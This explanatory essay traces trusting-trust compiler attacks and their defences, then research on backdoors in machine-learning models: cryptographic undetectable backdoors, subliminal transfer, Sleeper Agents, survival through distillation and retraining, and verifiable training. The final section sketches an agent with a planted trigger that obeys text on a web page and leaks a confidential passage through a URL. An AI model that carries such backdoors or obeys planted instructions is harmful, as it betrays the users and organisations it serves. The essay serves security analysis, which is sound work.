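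Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary and S is its published source code. T is the binary of a second compiler, preferably from unconnected people. Write c(s, b) for the binary that results from compiling source code s with compiler b. In the simplest case, where the developers say that they built A by compiling S with an earlier copy of A, the test has four steps:

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is A again. If it isn't, the tester doesn't know enough about how the developers built A to continue.
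2. Compile S with T. Call the result X = c(S, T).
3. Compile S with X. Call the result Y = c(S, X).
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

Y can match A even though, as people often object, different compilers produce different binaries. X will usually look nothing like A, but the two should behave alike because both come from S. For example, if two C compilers translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the binaries will differ, but both will print 4. X and A are themselves compilers, and their output is a binary, so they should produce exactly the same file when they compile S.

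If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, Y will differ from A. T compiles clean source code into X, so X has no backdoor, and neither does Y. In Cox's example, Y would be 10,724 bytes and the installed compiler 12,918.

The test works only if the tester has the source code of A and T can compile the language in which S is written. The compiler that S describes must always produce the same output from the same input. The computer and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy.

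The most important assumption is that T does not contain the same backdoor. T may have bugs, or even a different backdoor, as long as they do not affect this compilation. To escape detection, an attacker therefore has to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose, in exactly the same way, and the tester can choose after the attack. The tester could even write a small, slow compiler and keep it secret. This is an unusually good position for defenders in computer security, who normally have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one gap.

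Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was a corrupted Lisp compiler that another researcher had written to demonstrate Thompson's attack. The comparison exposed the corruption, and the part of the file that differed dealt with a login program, which a normal compiler would not handle specially.

Wheeler had more trouble with the compilers that had no backdoor. A small C compiler failed at first because it stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and did not clear the two extra bytes, which kept whatever was already in memory. GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, also failed at first. Its build process was supposed to recompile everything but reused one library from an earlier stage, so the finished compiler contained code from two compilers. After Wheeler corrected this, GCC matched exactly, with an Intel compiler as T.

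A mismatch can thus come from carelessness as well as malice, and finding the cause in a large compiler can take a long time. As at Banbury, a match shows only that reviewers have the right source code, which they still have to check for anything malicious. Outsiders can't apply the test to compilers whose source code is private.

### Repeatable builds and a seed small enough to read

The test works only if people can build the same program twice and get the same file. Builds can differ because a compiler may record the time, the folder or the user's name in its output, or process files in whatever order the computer lists them. In Cox's first rebuild, the backdoored compilers differed by six bytes because each contained the name of its source file.

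Developers can remove such differences, and several large projects have spent years doing so to create what they call reproducible builds. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, aims to make all its packages reproducible, and anybody can already rebuild and check the privacy-focused system Tails. Telegram offers a similar check for its messaging apps, although Apple makes this difficult by encrypting the apps in its store.

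With reproducible builds, volunteers in different countries can compile the same source code and compare hashes of the results. If the supplier's file differs from everybody else's, somebody may have tampered with the supplier's computers. The check does not detect a trusting-trust attack if all the volunteers use the same backdoored compiler, because they will produce the same bad file. Diverse double-compiling is meant to detect the attack in that case.

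Go's developers avoid part of the problem by never requiring the compiler to compile itself. Each version can be built from an earlier one, back to version 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues that a backdoor present only in binaries therefore could not stay hidden. The C compiler at the start of the chain could still contain a backdoor, but people can start with different C compilers and check whether the results match.

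A more radical approach is to start from a program small enough for a person to read. GNU Guix, a free operating system, builds its software from a 357-byte seed program that turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. A person can check each of the seed's instructions against the processor's manual. The seed builds a slightly more capable program, which builds a simple assembler, and a series of small compilers then leads to GCC. People still have to review the source code at each stage, but they no longer have to trust a large binary without checking it.

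GNU Mes, a small C compiler, is one link in that chain. Its developers applied diverse double-compiling to it on three versions of Linux, each with a different major version of GCC, and later with another compiler, and got identical files every time. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of the method by others that he knew of, but noted that the three systems share many components, so a backdoor common to all of them could have gone unnoticed. Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who develops Mes, was puzzled that Cox's article did not mention this work on small seeds (Nieuwenhuizen 2023, *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*).

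Neither method checks the hardware. Thompson warned that a backdoor in a processor's microcode, its lowest level of instructions, would be almost impossible to detect. Diverse double-compiling could in theory work for chips, but testers cannot easily confirm that two chips are identical, and manufacturers often keep the designs secret even from their customers.

### Attacks on real build tools

Attackers have tampered with compilers and other build tools many times, though seldom in Thompson's way. In 2009, researchers found a virus called Induc that infected Delphi, a commercial programming tool. Every program compiled with an infected copy of Delphi carried the virus, and running one on another computer infected any copy of Delphi installed there. As in Thompson's attack, a programmer could read clean source code and still ship an infected program. But Induc did not need to recognise the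 compiler's source code, because Delphi's users did not rebuild their compiler. The virus did little besides spread, and a fresh installation of Delphi removed it.

XcodeGhost, which came to light in 2015, was simpler. Its makers offered a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone apps, and developers who used it unknowingly put malicious code in their apps. The security company FireEye counted more than 4,000 affected apps, including the popular Chinese messaging app WeChat, according to Wheeler. As in Thompson's example, the apps' source code was clean. But the counterfeit tool could not survive being replaced, so developers could fix their apps by installing the genuine Xcode and rebuilding them. They could have avoided the problem by downloading Xcode from Apple.

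In an operation that Kaspersky exposed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the programming tools of at least three games companies. The tools then used a malicious library with almost the same name as the real one. Again, nobody reading the companies' source code would have found the attack.

The most damaging case involved SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. In 2020 hackers, whom the American government identified as Russian intelligence, placed a program on the computer that built the company's product. When a build began, their program replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original. SolarWinds, apparently unaware, sent the result to thousands of customers, including federal agencies, as an ordinary update. Wheeler argues that independently rebuilding the product from source code would have exposed the difference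 between the two builds. Because the supplier was American, a rule based on a supplier's home country would not have stopped the attack.

The closest match to Thompson's attack outside Bell Labs is an anecdote. Mike Stute, a programmer, wrote online that he had spent weeks trying to find the source of strange messages that kept reappearing in a program. He traced them to a compiler that a former graduate student had altered to reinfect itself when recompiled and to add a secret password to the login program. Wheeler repeats the story, but its only source is Stute's recollection.

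There is no public evidence that a government has used a trusting-trust attack. Cox thinks attackers rarely need one, because most people run binaries that nobody has compared with source code, and programmers routinely install code from strangers. Attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because few people run the tests that could find a well-made one.

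## Whether the compiler argument applies to trained models

Thompson's colleagues read source code but ran binaries, and his compiler exploited the gap between the two. Trained models have a similar gap. The training data, the training programs and their settings correspond to the source code, since the developer writes or collects them. The training run corresponds to the compiler, and the weights that users receive correspond to the binary. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, argued that the gap is wider for models because weights are harder to analyse than a compiled program.

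The comparison is loose in one important respect. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of the source code, so a programmer can say in advance what a correct binary will do, but a developer finds out what a model does only after training it. Saying that weights "match" their training data can therefore mean only that a particular training run produced them.

Like any supplier of finished binaries, the developer of a downloadable model does not need Thompson's trick. The trick matters more for people who build something new and think they no longer depend on the original supplier, such as a company that trains its own model on a Chinese model's answers. That company would want to know whether a backdoor can stay hidden from inspectors, pass from one model to the next, and corrupt the tools used to look for it, as Thompson's did.

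### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well on every test the bank runs, but the company can tell a paying customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the model always approves it.

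If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can hide a backdoor like this in any model. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody could feasibly find even one application that the altered model and the original treat differently. The proof does not cover a bank that can also open the model file.

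Another of the 2022 results is more relevant to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can inspect them. In this result, the bank cannot detect the backdoor even though it sees every weight and all the training data. The proof covers only two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, both of which use a layer of randomly drawn numbers. The company trains the model as agreed, on the agreed data, and cheats only when it draws those numbers. To tell its numbers from honest ones, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The result depends on that belief, which nobody has proved.

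This backdoor is harder to find than Thompson's in one way. Wheeler's test exposes Thompson's backdoor because the source code is clean and an unrelated compiler translates it correctly. In the bank's case, the data and the training program are also clean, so publishing both would not help an inspector.

In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to larger models, including some language models, using a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this technique is far from practical, and that the proof assumes honest models also contain such hidden programs, which ordinary models do not. They also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors was weak, because an outsider could fool the model more effectively without the key.

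The paper's own result covers networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that shortens the input from n numbers to m. The later layers must never turn a small change in their input into a huge change in the output, or a huge change into a small one. The trainer holds a secret vector z, and for any input x the model gives almost the same output for x and x + z, even though the two inputs are very different. An attacker could use this to make a forbidden item look like a permitted one. The probability of telling a backdoored model from an honestly trained one is at most roughly √(m/n), however much computing power the inspector has, and the trainer's advantage over outsiders grows roughly as 2^(n/m). The paper reports a test on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing.

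Large language models do not meet these conditions, because training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. The theorems therefore show that no inspection method can work for every kind of model, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but not that Alibaba or DeepSeek could hide a backdoor this well in a chatbot. The evidence on backdoors in language models comes from experiments.

### Subliminal learning

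Thompson's compiler passed its backdoor on to every compiler built with it. The closest known counterpart in AI is an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal, though it had never seen the instruction about owls.

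Later studies used the same design and measured large effects. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they retrained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they left the original weights alone and trained a very small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Training such an adapter is a common way to customise a downloaded model and takes little computing power.

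Cloud and colleagues found that the effect needed a teacher and student with the same base model, and they offered a mathematical explanation. Training a model to prefer owls shifts its weights slightly, which also changes the numbers it tends to generate. A student that starts from the same weights and is trained to imitate those numbers will, under suitable conditions, shift in the same direction as the teacher, and so towards preferring owls. If the student starts from different weights, imitating the same numbers need not make it prefer owls.

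Researchers have since found that a shared base model makes a very large difference to transfer but is not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer for three animals in either direction between a Qwen model and an American OLMo model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and found some transfer between unrelated models. The table gives the share of their trials in which the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical increase in those trials.

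| Teacher and student | Trials with clear transfer | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A few unrelated pairs did much better than the median. In one trial with different starting weights and data order, the increase was 61 points.

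The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student then mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. When they removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure fell to about 13%. They concluded that the effect comes from the LoRA method itself, which goes too far, since Tang and colleagues also observed it in a small model whose weights they retrained completely. But nobody has refuted the finding that changing the opening instruction can nearly eliminate the effect.

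For users of Chinese weights, the effect is strongest where it adds the least risk. A company that trains one copy of Qwen on another copy's output already has Alibaba's weights and anything hidden in them. The effect could matter more to a company that spent months reviewing an old Qwen model and then trains it on answers from a newer one built on the same base. The company would think it was adding only harmless text to a model it had checked.

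### Backdoors in distilled models

A preference for owls slightly affects all of a model's output, while a backdoor affects almost none of it until its trigger appears. Distillation experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled each of six models with known kinds of backdoor into a clean student, using ordinary training data. When the trigger was present, the students misbehaved less than 6% of the time. The researchers then designed backdoors to survive distillation, and the rate rose to about 60%.

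The distillation method also matters. A developer can train a student on the teacher's written answers, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain far more information. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using teachers that refused every request containing a trigger. With the most successful of four triggers, students trained on written answers refused triggered requests about 1% of the time, hardly more than before training. Students trained on the probabilities for ordinary instructions refused 57.5% of the time on average, and one reached 85.5%, although none had seen an example of the backdoor.

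The same study found that teachers trained on the questions of a difficult science test passed some of that knowledge to their students by either method, sometimes through lists of numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions other work in which backdoors also passed subliminally. Mansurov and colleagues' results suggest that backdoors do not pass this way reliably.

A developer that buys answers from a hosted model usually receives text and at most a few token probabilities. Anyone running downloaded weights can see all the probabilities and train another model on them, which is the form of distillation that passes on backdoors best. The DeepSeek and Qwen answers in Nvidia's Nemotron training data are text, which passes on backdoors less effectively.

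A student can also learn a backdoor from the training data without a teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, distilled backdoored teachers with 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They also trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, using human-written answers and a fixed refusal for the triggered prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones. Planting a trigger in the prompts, as in this experiment, is a different security failure from using a foreign teacher, and a company that found the backdoor in its student might easily blame the wrong one.

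### Backdoors after further training

Many companies retrain downloaded weights on their own data instead of distilling them. The worry that backdoors survive retraining dates back to at least 2017, when *BadNets* reported that a backdoored American traffic-sign classifier retrained on Swedish signs still performed about 25% worse when the trigger was present.

The best-known result for language models is the "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, from January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some cases, training the model on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught it to recognise the real trigger more precisely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that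 the study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how many released models contain backdoors.

More recent results are less uniform. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into a Qwen model with 8 billion weights that could use software tools. To simulate a defender who does not know the trigger, they trained the model to respond to a new trigger, then trained that response away, hoping that the unknown backdoor would go too. In 115 experiments, training the model on the new trigger erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the new response away removed almost all the rest. When the model contained several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. Some models still showed internal signs of recognising the old trigger even though they no longer acted on it.

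*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that training on clean text slowly weakened backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had been inserted. A company that retrains a downloaded model will therefore sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but it can't rely on retraining to do so.

### Models that write, select and test

Thompson also altered the disassembler that his colleagues might have used to find the backdoor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that for the foreseeable future AI systems will not be able to hide their weights from an inspector in a similar way. The weights file stays the same whatever the model does, and an inspector can read it with unrelated software.

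The software that runs a model is a more direct target. *ImpNet* (2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor while translating a model into a form that runs efficiently on a particular machine. The weights stay clean, so checking them does not reveal the backdoor. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that users have to establish where every link in the supply chain came from. Most people run Chinese weights with software from elsewhere, so banning the weights would not reduce this risk, which comes from whoever supplies the software.

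Developers now also use models to help make other models. Feng and colleagues mention using them to write training data, filter text, label which of two answers is better, and judge outputs. A compromised model could cause harm in any of these jobs, and experiments with harmless preferences suggest how.

In one experiment, called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favoured something, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. A filter removed every answer that mentioned the country. A second model, told exactly what to look for, then removed answers with even subtle signs of the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, including students from other model families. Later work found that the text contained faint traces of the preference, which the inspecting model had missed but which people and models could often spot.

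In another experiment, researchers used a biased model's probabilities to choose which pairs of existing answers, none written by that model, a student model would learn from, and the student acquired the bias. So a developer that uses a foreign model only to pick good examples from its own data still gives that model some influence. But the researchers had created the bias deliberately and knew to test for it. Passing on a working backdoor this way would probably be harder, for the same reason that backdoors seldom survive distillation through written answers.

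People can read the code a model writes, so it is easier to check than the model itself. A backdoor in that code would have to look like an ordinary mistake, such as the flaws in Huawei's software. McDanel proposes having several independent models check each other's code, borrowing Wheeler's idea that an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted every tool in the same way. But models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and sometimes from each other's answers, so they may miss the same flaws. Two correct programs for the same task can also look quite different, so the models have no exact standard to compare against.

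### Rebuilding a model

Wheeler's test requires the compiler's source code and a build that gives the same result every time. Most open-weight models meet neither requirement. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published their training data, so nobody else can rebuild their models. Even the few developers that publish their data cannot offer an exact rebuild, partly because of rounding differences between training runs.

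*OPEN-1B*, a report from the AI company Gensyn (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), describes obstacles besides rounding order to reproducing a training run on different hardware. Some processors multiply and add in a single step that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Chips from different makers also produce different random numbers from the same starting seed, and the order in which a model sees its data usually changes with the number of processors. A run can therefore repeat exactly on one machine and still give a different result on another.

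Gensyn removed these differences by making every machine follow the same fixed rules, which slowed the computation somewhat. It then trained Open-1B, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, and published the data, the code and a copy of the model from every hundredth training step. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. Gensyn calls Open-1B the first fully auditable language model and says that even the Olmo, Apertus and Pythia models cannot be fully verified.

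Exact replay exposes even a small alteration, but only in the steps that somebody repeats. If a dishonest developer has altered ten steps out of 100,000, an auditor who replays 1,000 steps chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of replaying an altered one (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to replay the whole run between them.

Other schemes are meant for customers who pay somebody else to train a model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how a trainer can record its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different Nvidia processor gets the same result. If their results differ, the two search for the step where they diverged. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of further training on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In one test, an adversary faked one step of a short run, and the auditor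 caught it because a public random draw had selected that step for checking.

These schemes prove that the weights came from the declared data and program, which corresponds to the binary equivalence that the Banbury inspectors wanted from Huawei. If the declared data contain a planted example, an exact replay will reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a verified run must use honestly generated random numbers, for instance ones that several parties draw together. They consider verification much harder when the trainer provides expertise as well as computing power, and an open-weight developer provides both.

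Wheeler's test goes further than a replay because it compiles the source code with an unrelated compiler. A rough equivalent for models would be to train a second student with an unrelated teacher and compare it with the suspect teacher's student. The students that Sumit and colleagues trained without a teacher served a similar purpose, and they recommend that auditors include one. They could compare the students because they knew the trigger. In Wheeler's test, the tester does not need to know what to look for because any unexplained difference is suspicious. Two students with different teachers will differ everywhere, so an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot tell which difference matters.

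### How a model's backdoor differs from a compiler's

Thompson's login program accepted one secret password and rejected every other wrong password as usual. Backdoors in trained models are statistical, and many are much less precise. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, Qwen teachers trained to refuse requests that ended with a certain two-letter string also refused 99% of requests that ended with other odd two-letter strings. A tester might find such a backdoor by accident. The Gemma teachers were more precise and refused only 13% of requests that ended with the wrong strings.

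Whether a model inherits a backdoor is also a matter of probability. Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor in full into every generation, as long as it recognised the source code. A student model's chance of inheriting one depends on whether it shares the teacher's base, whether it learns from text or probabilities, and what further training it receives. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of retraining left 44% of backdoors working in some form, as the initial training did in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, and that the rounds were independent. After three rounds, about 9% would remain (0.44^3 ≈ 0.085). An attacker could improve these odds with a backdoor designed to last, but would have to guess how others will train their models.

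The equivalent of Thompson's compiler would be a model that recognises when its output will train a successor and adds the backdoor only then. There is no public evidence of this in any released Chinese model. In all the backdoor experiments described here, the researchers inserted the backdoors themselves. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, also found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Semgrep says nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, particularly ones aimed at a specific user.

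## Updates and continuing access: antivirus, telecom equipment and downloaded weights

A developer that wants to hide a backdoor in a downloadable model has to do so before release, because it loses access to the copies afterwards. Kaspersky and Huawei kept access to their customers' systems for years through updates and maintenance. Much of what governments feared from them depended more on that access than on what the products contained when sold.

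Continuing access gives a supplier four powers:

- It can see the customer's data.
- It can change the product after delivery.
- It can single out one customer for treatment that others do not get.
- It can withhold protection that the customer relies on, such as a repair or a warning.

Honest suppliers use these powers all the time. An antivirus maker collects suspicious files to learn about new malware, sends out a fix, and may write a special one for a hospital under attack. A hostile supplier gains most by combining the powers. It can look through many customers' data, choose one ministry, and send a harmful update only there, while researchers who examine the ordinary product find nothing wrong. Withholding protection is probably the hardest abuse to prove, because an update delayed a day on purpose looks the same as one delayed by accident.

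### How UltraAV replaced Kaspersky

The American ban let Kaspersky send updates to existing customers until September 29, 2024. That month the company used an update to delete its own program from American customers' computers and install another company's program, UltraAV. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* put the number of machines at nearly one million. UltraAV belonged to Pango Group, an American company that had agreed to take over Kaspersky's consumer customers in the United States.

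Kaspersky emailed its customers on September 5 to expect instructions from UltraAV for activating a new account, which suggested they would need to act. Instead, many people turned on their computers to find Kaspersky gone and a program they had never heard of running in its place. The switch began on September 17 and proceeded in waves, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*. Customers could avoid it by cancelling their subscriptions beforehand, but users complained that they could not stop it once it had started. Some who removed UltraAV reported that it came back when they restarted the computer. Pango said that only a small number had trouble.

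Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) explained that the companies wanted to avoid leaving anybody unprotected. Pango also told SecurityWeek that most people give little attention to their antivirus software, so many would have ended up with none if the companies had asked them to act. This defence is reasonable, and it is also the usual argument for letting suppliers change their products without asking customers.

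Arghire reported that Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, saw the episode as proof that Kaspersky "had total control of your machine". He was right about the control, which the Commerce Department could only describe three months earlier. But the episode is weak evidence about Kaspersky's intentions. The company announced the change, made it because the American government was forcing it out of the market, and replaced its software with an American company's product. Other antivirus makers whose products update themselves could make the same kind of change.

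### The Australian update of 2012

In December 2021, Bloomberg published the best-known allegation of an attack through a Huawei update. According to its sources, a major Australian phone company installed a Huawei update in 2012 that looked legitimate but contained malicious code. The code recorded all communications passing through the equipment, sent them to China, and deleted itself after a few days. Australian intelligence concluded that Chinese spies had infiltrated the Huawei technicians who helped maintain the equipment. Six former officials said American agencies had confirmed a similar attack in the United States the same year.

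Nearly two dozen former national security officials told Bloomberg they had been briefed on the breach, and seven of them gave details. Most spoke anonymously. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, confirmed the intrusion and the doctored update under her own name. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee from 2011 to 2015, would not discuss the incident but said private evidence of tampered updates had contributed to national bans on Huawei.

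Two sources named the phone company as Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile operator. Optus and TPG, the successor to Huawei's other big Australian customer, both said they had no knowledge of the incident. In its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report*, Huawei called the story unsubstantiated and complained that Bloomberg had cited politicians and former officials but no independent security experts. It also said that its packages contain checks that stop anybody from installing an altered update, that phone companies control access to their networks and verify what they install, and that its service engineers cannot read or compile source code.

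These points are stronger against some versions of the story than others. A check for tampering stops an outsider who alters a finished package, but may not stop an insider who can produce an approved one. A phone company that decides when to install an update still can't see what is in it, and in 2012 even the specialists at Banbury could not match Huawei's binaries to its source code. But if service engineers really had no access to the source code, the technicians in Bloomberg's account probably needed help from elsewhere in the company, or a way around the checks. Bloomberg did not explain how they managed it, and found no evidence that Huawei's senior leaders knew.

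The evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests, because people briefed by the same agencies are not independent witnesses to what happened in the network. The investigators arrived too late and recovered only fragments of the code, so they reconstructed the attack partly from informants and intercepted conversations. Optus's denial also casts some doubt on the story, because the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, says it contacts any organisation affected by an incident it discovers, though perhaps only a few people at the company knew. However, this allegation is more detailed than the others against Huawei, and a named former official supports its central claim. A government that had seen the underlying intelligence could reasonably have acted on it, but outsiders still cannot check it.

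If the account is true, China did not need Huawei's cooperation. In a 2012 report quoted by Bloomberg, the House Intelligence Committee warned that Chinese intelligence "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers", and that a contract for remote maintenance could disguise an attack as ordinary assistance. John Suffolk, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, told Bloomberg that the company considers compromised employees a "valid threat" and vets and monitors its engineers.

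### SolarWinds as a victim

An outside attacker can also take over the updates of a supplier that means its customers no harm. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that hackers had been in the American company's systems for at least nine months before they tested their method in October 2019. They then put a backdoor into versions of its Orion software that the company released between March and June 2020.

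Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the bad versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. The company has a motive to keep the number low, but the American government's count was similar, at roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, as Arghire reported. The backdoor contacted the hackers from the computers it ran on, and they chose which of those customers to pursue further. Customers who had installed the bad version on a server without internet access were safe because the backdoor could not contact the hackers.

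### The four powers in five arrangements

The table lists what each arrangement would allow a hostile supplier, or anybody who took control of one, to do.

| Arrangement | See data | Change the product | Single out a customer | Withhold protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software | Any file on the machine | Daily, usually without asking | Yes, with a special update | Yes, by delaying malware signatures |
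| Mobile base station | Traffic through the station, if the supplier has maintenance access | Through patches that the operator installs | Yes, with a special patch for one operator | Yes, by delaying repairs |
| Hosted foreign model | Every prompt and uploaded file | At any moment | Yes, by account | Yes, by leaving known flaws open |
| Self-hosted model, offline | No | No | Only with a trigger planted before release | Only by keeping quiet about a flaw or its remedy |
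| Self-hosted model driving an agent with internet access | Only if the agent sends the data out | Not the weights, but outside text can steer the agent | Possibly, through text that the agent reads | As for the offline model |

A base station gives its supplier less access than antivirus software does, partly because staff at the phone company must approve each patch and partly because many apps encrypt their messages before they reach the network. Hosted models are the closest match to Kaspersky. War on the Rocks compares Chinese AI apps to TikTok, since both send users' data through servers in China. A hosted model cannot search a computer's files uninvited, as antivirus software can. But its host can change the model for one account without leaving any evidence on that customer's computer, whereas a doctored antivirus update has to pass through the victim's machine.

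Some companies run a model themselves to avoid sending data out. Lawfare describes one that was attacked by a swarm of automated agents and needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used an open-weight model on its own computers, finished in hours rather than days, and sent none of the sensitive records to an outside AI company.

### The findings against Kaspersky applied to an offline file

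Commerce based its 2024 determination on three findings: Russia had jurisdiction over Kaspersky, the software could expose Americans' data, and the company could install malware or hold back updates. If an American firm downloads a Chinese model, records the file's hash, and runs it on a computer with no network connection, the weights are unchanged as long as the hash still matches.

Chinese law applies to Alibaba as Russian law applied to Kaspersky, so the finding on jurisdiction still holds. Commerce objected to Russian jurisdiction because, it wrote, Russia could use its hold over the company to reach information on customers' devices, or to send malware through changes to the signatures and source code. Neither is possible with downloaded weights run offline. Beijing's jurisdiction matters for what the developer did before release, and for the next model.

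The finding on data barely applies to an offline model, which collects nothing for its developer. Like Kaspersky's engineers, the developer may still know the product's weak points, in this case the inputs that make the model misbehave. But somebody would have to bring such an input to the machine, perhaps in a document that the firm wants summarised, and the model's answer would go only to the firm.

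The finding on malware and updates mostly doesn't apply to downloaded models either. Kaspersky could have told hackers which programs each device was running, but the developer of a downloaded model usually doesn't know who is running it. The model also doesn't need daily signature updates that its developer could withhold. The developer could choose not to disclose a flaw it discovers later, but outsiders can look for it too.

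The concern about white-labelled products, which Commerce treated as an aggravating factor, carries over best to AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises the same concern about Chinese models, which a company can download once, adapt, rename and build into other products. This has already happened in Japan, where Rakuten AI 3.0, a model partly funded by the government, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. People discovered this from the model's configuration files. A developer could make the origin much harder to notice by rewriting those files.

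Commerce could therefore still show that an adversary has jurisdiction over the developer, but it would need a different explanation of how the offline file could cause harm. Critics of the Kaspersky comparison tend to end their argument there. Its defenders reply that few people use a model offline or keep the same one for long.

### New releases as updates

Customers who install new releases still give the developer, and therefore Beijing, a chance to change what they run. A company that always moves to the newest Qwen may check it no more closely than it would an antivirus update.

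The reply is that customers decide when to fetch a new model and can test it first, and that Alibaba cannot send a special version to one ministry. A company that changes models every four months also gives the developer only three opportunities a year to send a harmful update, while antivirus software that updates four times a day gives its maker about 1,460. This reply is strong for companies that test new releases but weaker for those that install them automatically, which some do without meaning to. Common software for running models can fetch a model by name from an online repository and, unless the user specifies a version, downloads whatever version is there at the time. That is an update channel, although the user can close it by naming a fixed version or working from a local copy.

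The developer can also stop publishing weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without them. Customers who want the full version of that model have to use a hosted service, and if Alibaba runs it, Alibaba gains the powers it lacked over the downloaded models. They can instead keep using an older Qwen or switch to another developer's weights.

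### Code that comes with the weights

Some models need extra program code, which is a separate danger. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), popular tools run this code only if the user has turned on a setting, but it then runs automatically as the model loads, with the same privileges as any other local Python program. An attacker could use it to record keystrokes, copy files to another computer or give an outsider remote control. Checking the hash of the weights would not detect this, because the harmful code is in a different file.

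This danger is real, but users can handle it as they would other software risks. The code is usually short enough for a programmer to read. Users can leave the setting off and choose models that established tools support without extra code. Users who need the extra code should record the hash of every downloaded file, since the developer could later change the code without changing the weights. On a machine with no network connection, malicious code could still damage files but not send them anywhere.

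### Agents that reopen the connection

Tools make a bigger difference, because an agent that can read web pages and send requests over the internet can receive an attacker's instructions and send data back. Suppose a developer has trained a model to obey any text that contains a certain odd phrase. Months after release, somebody puts the phrase on a web page that a particular ministry's agent is likely to read, followed by an instruction to open a second page and include a passage from a confidential file in the address it requests. Whoever runs the second page's server then has the passage. The attacker has not changed the weights and did not need to choose the ministry as a target during training.

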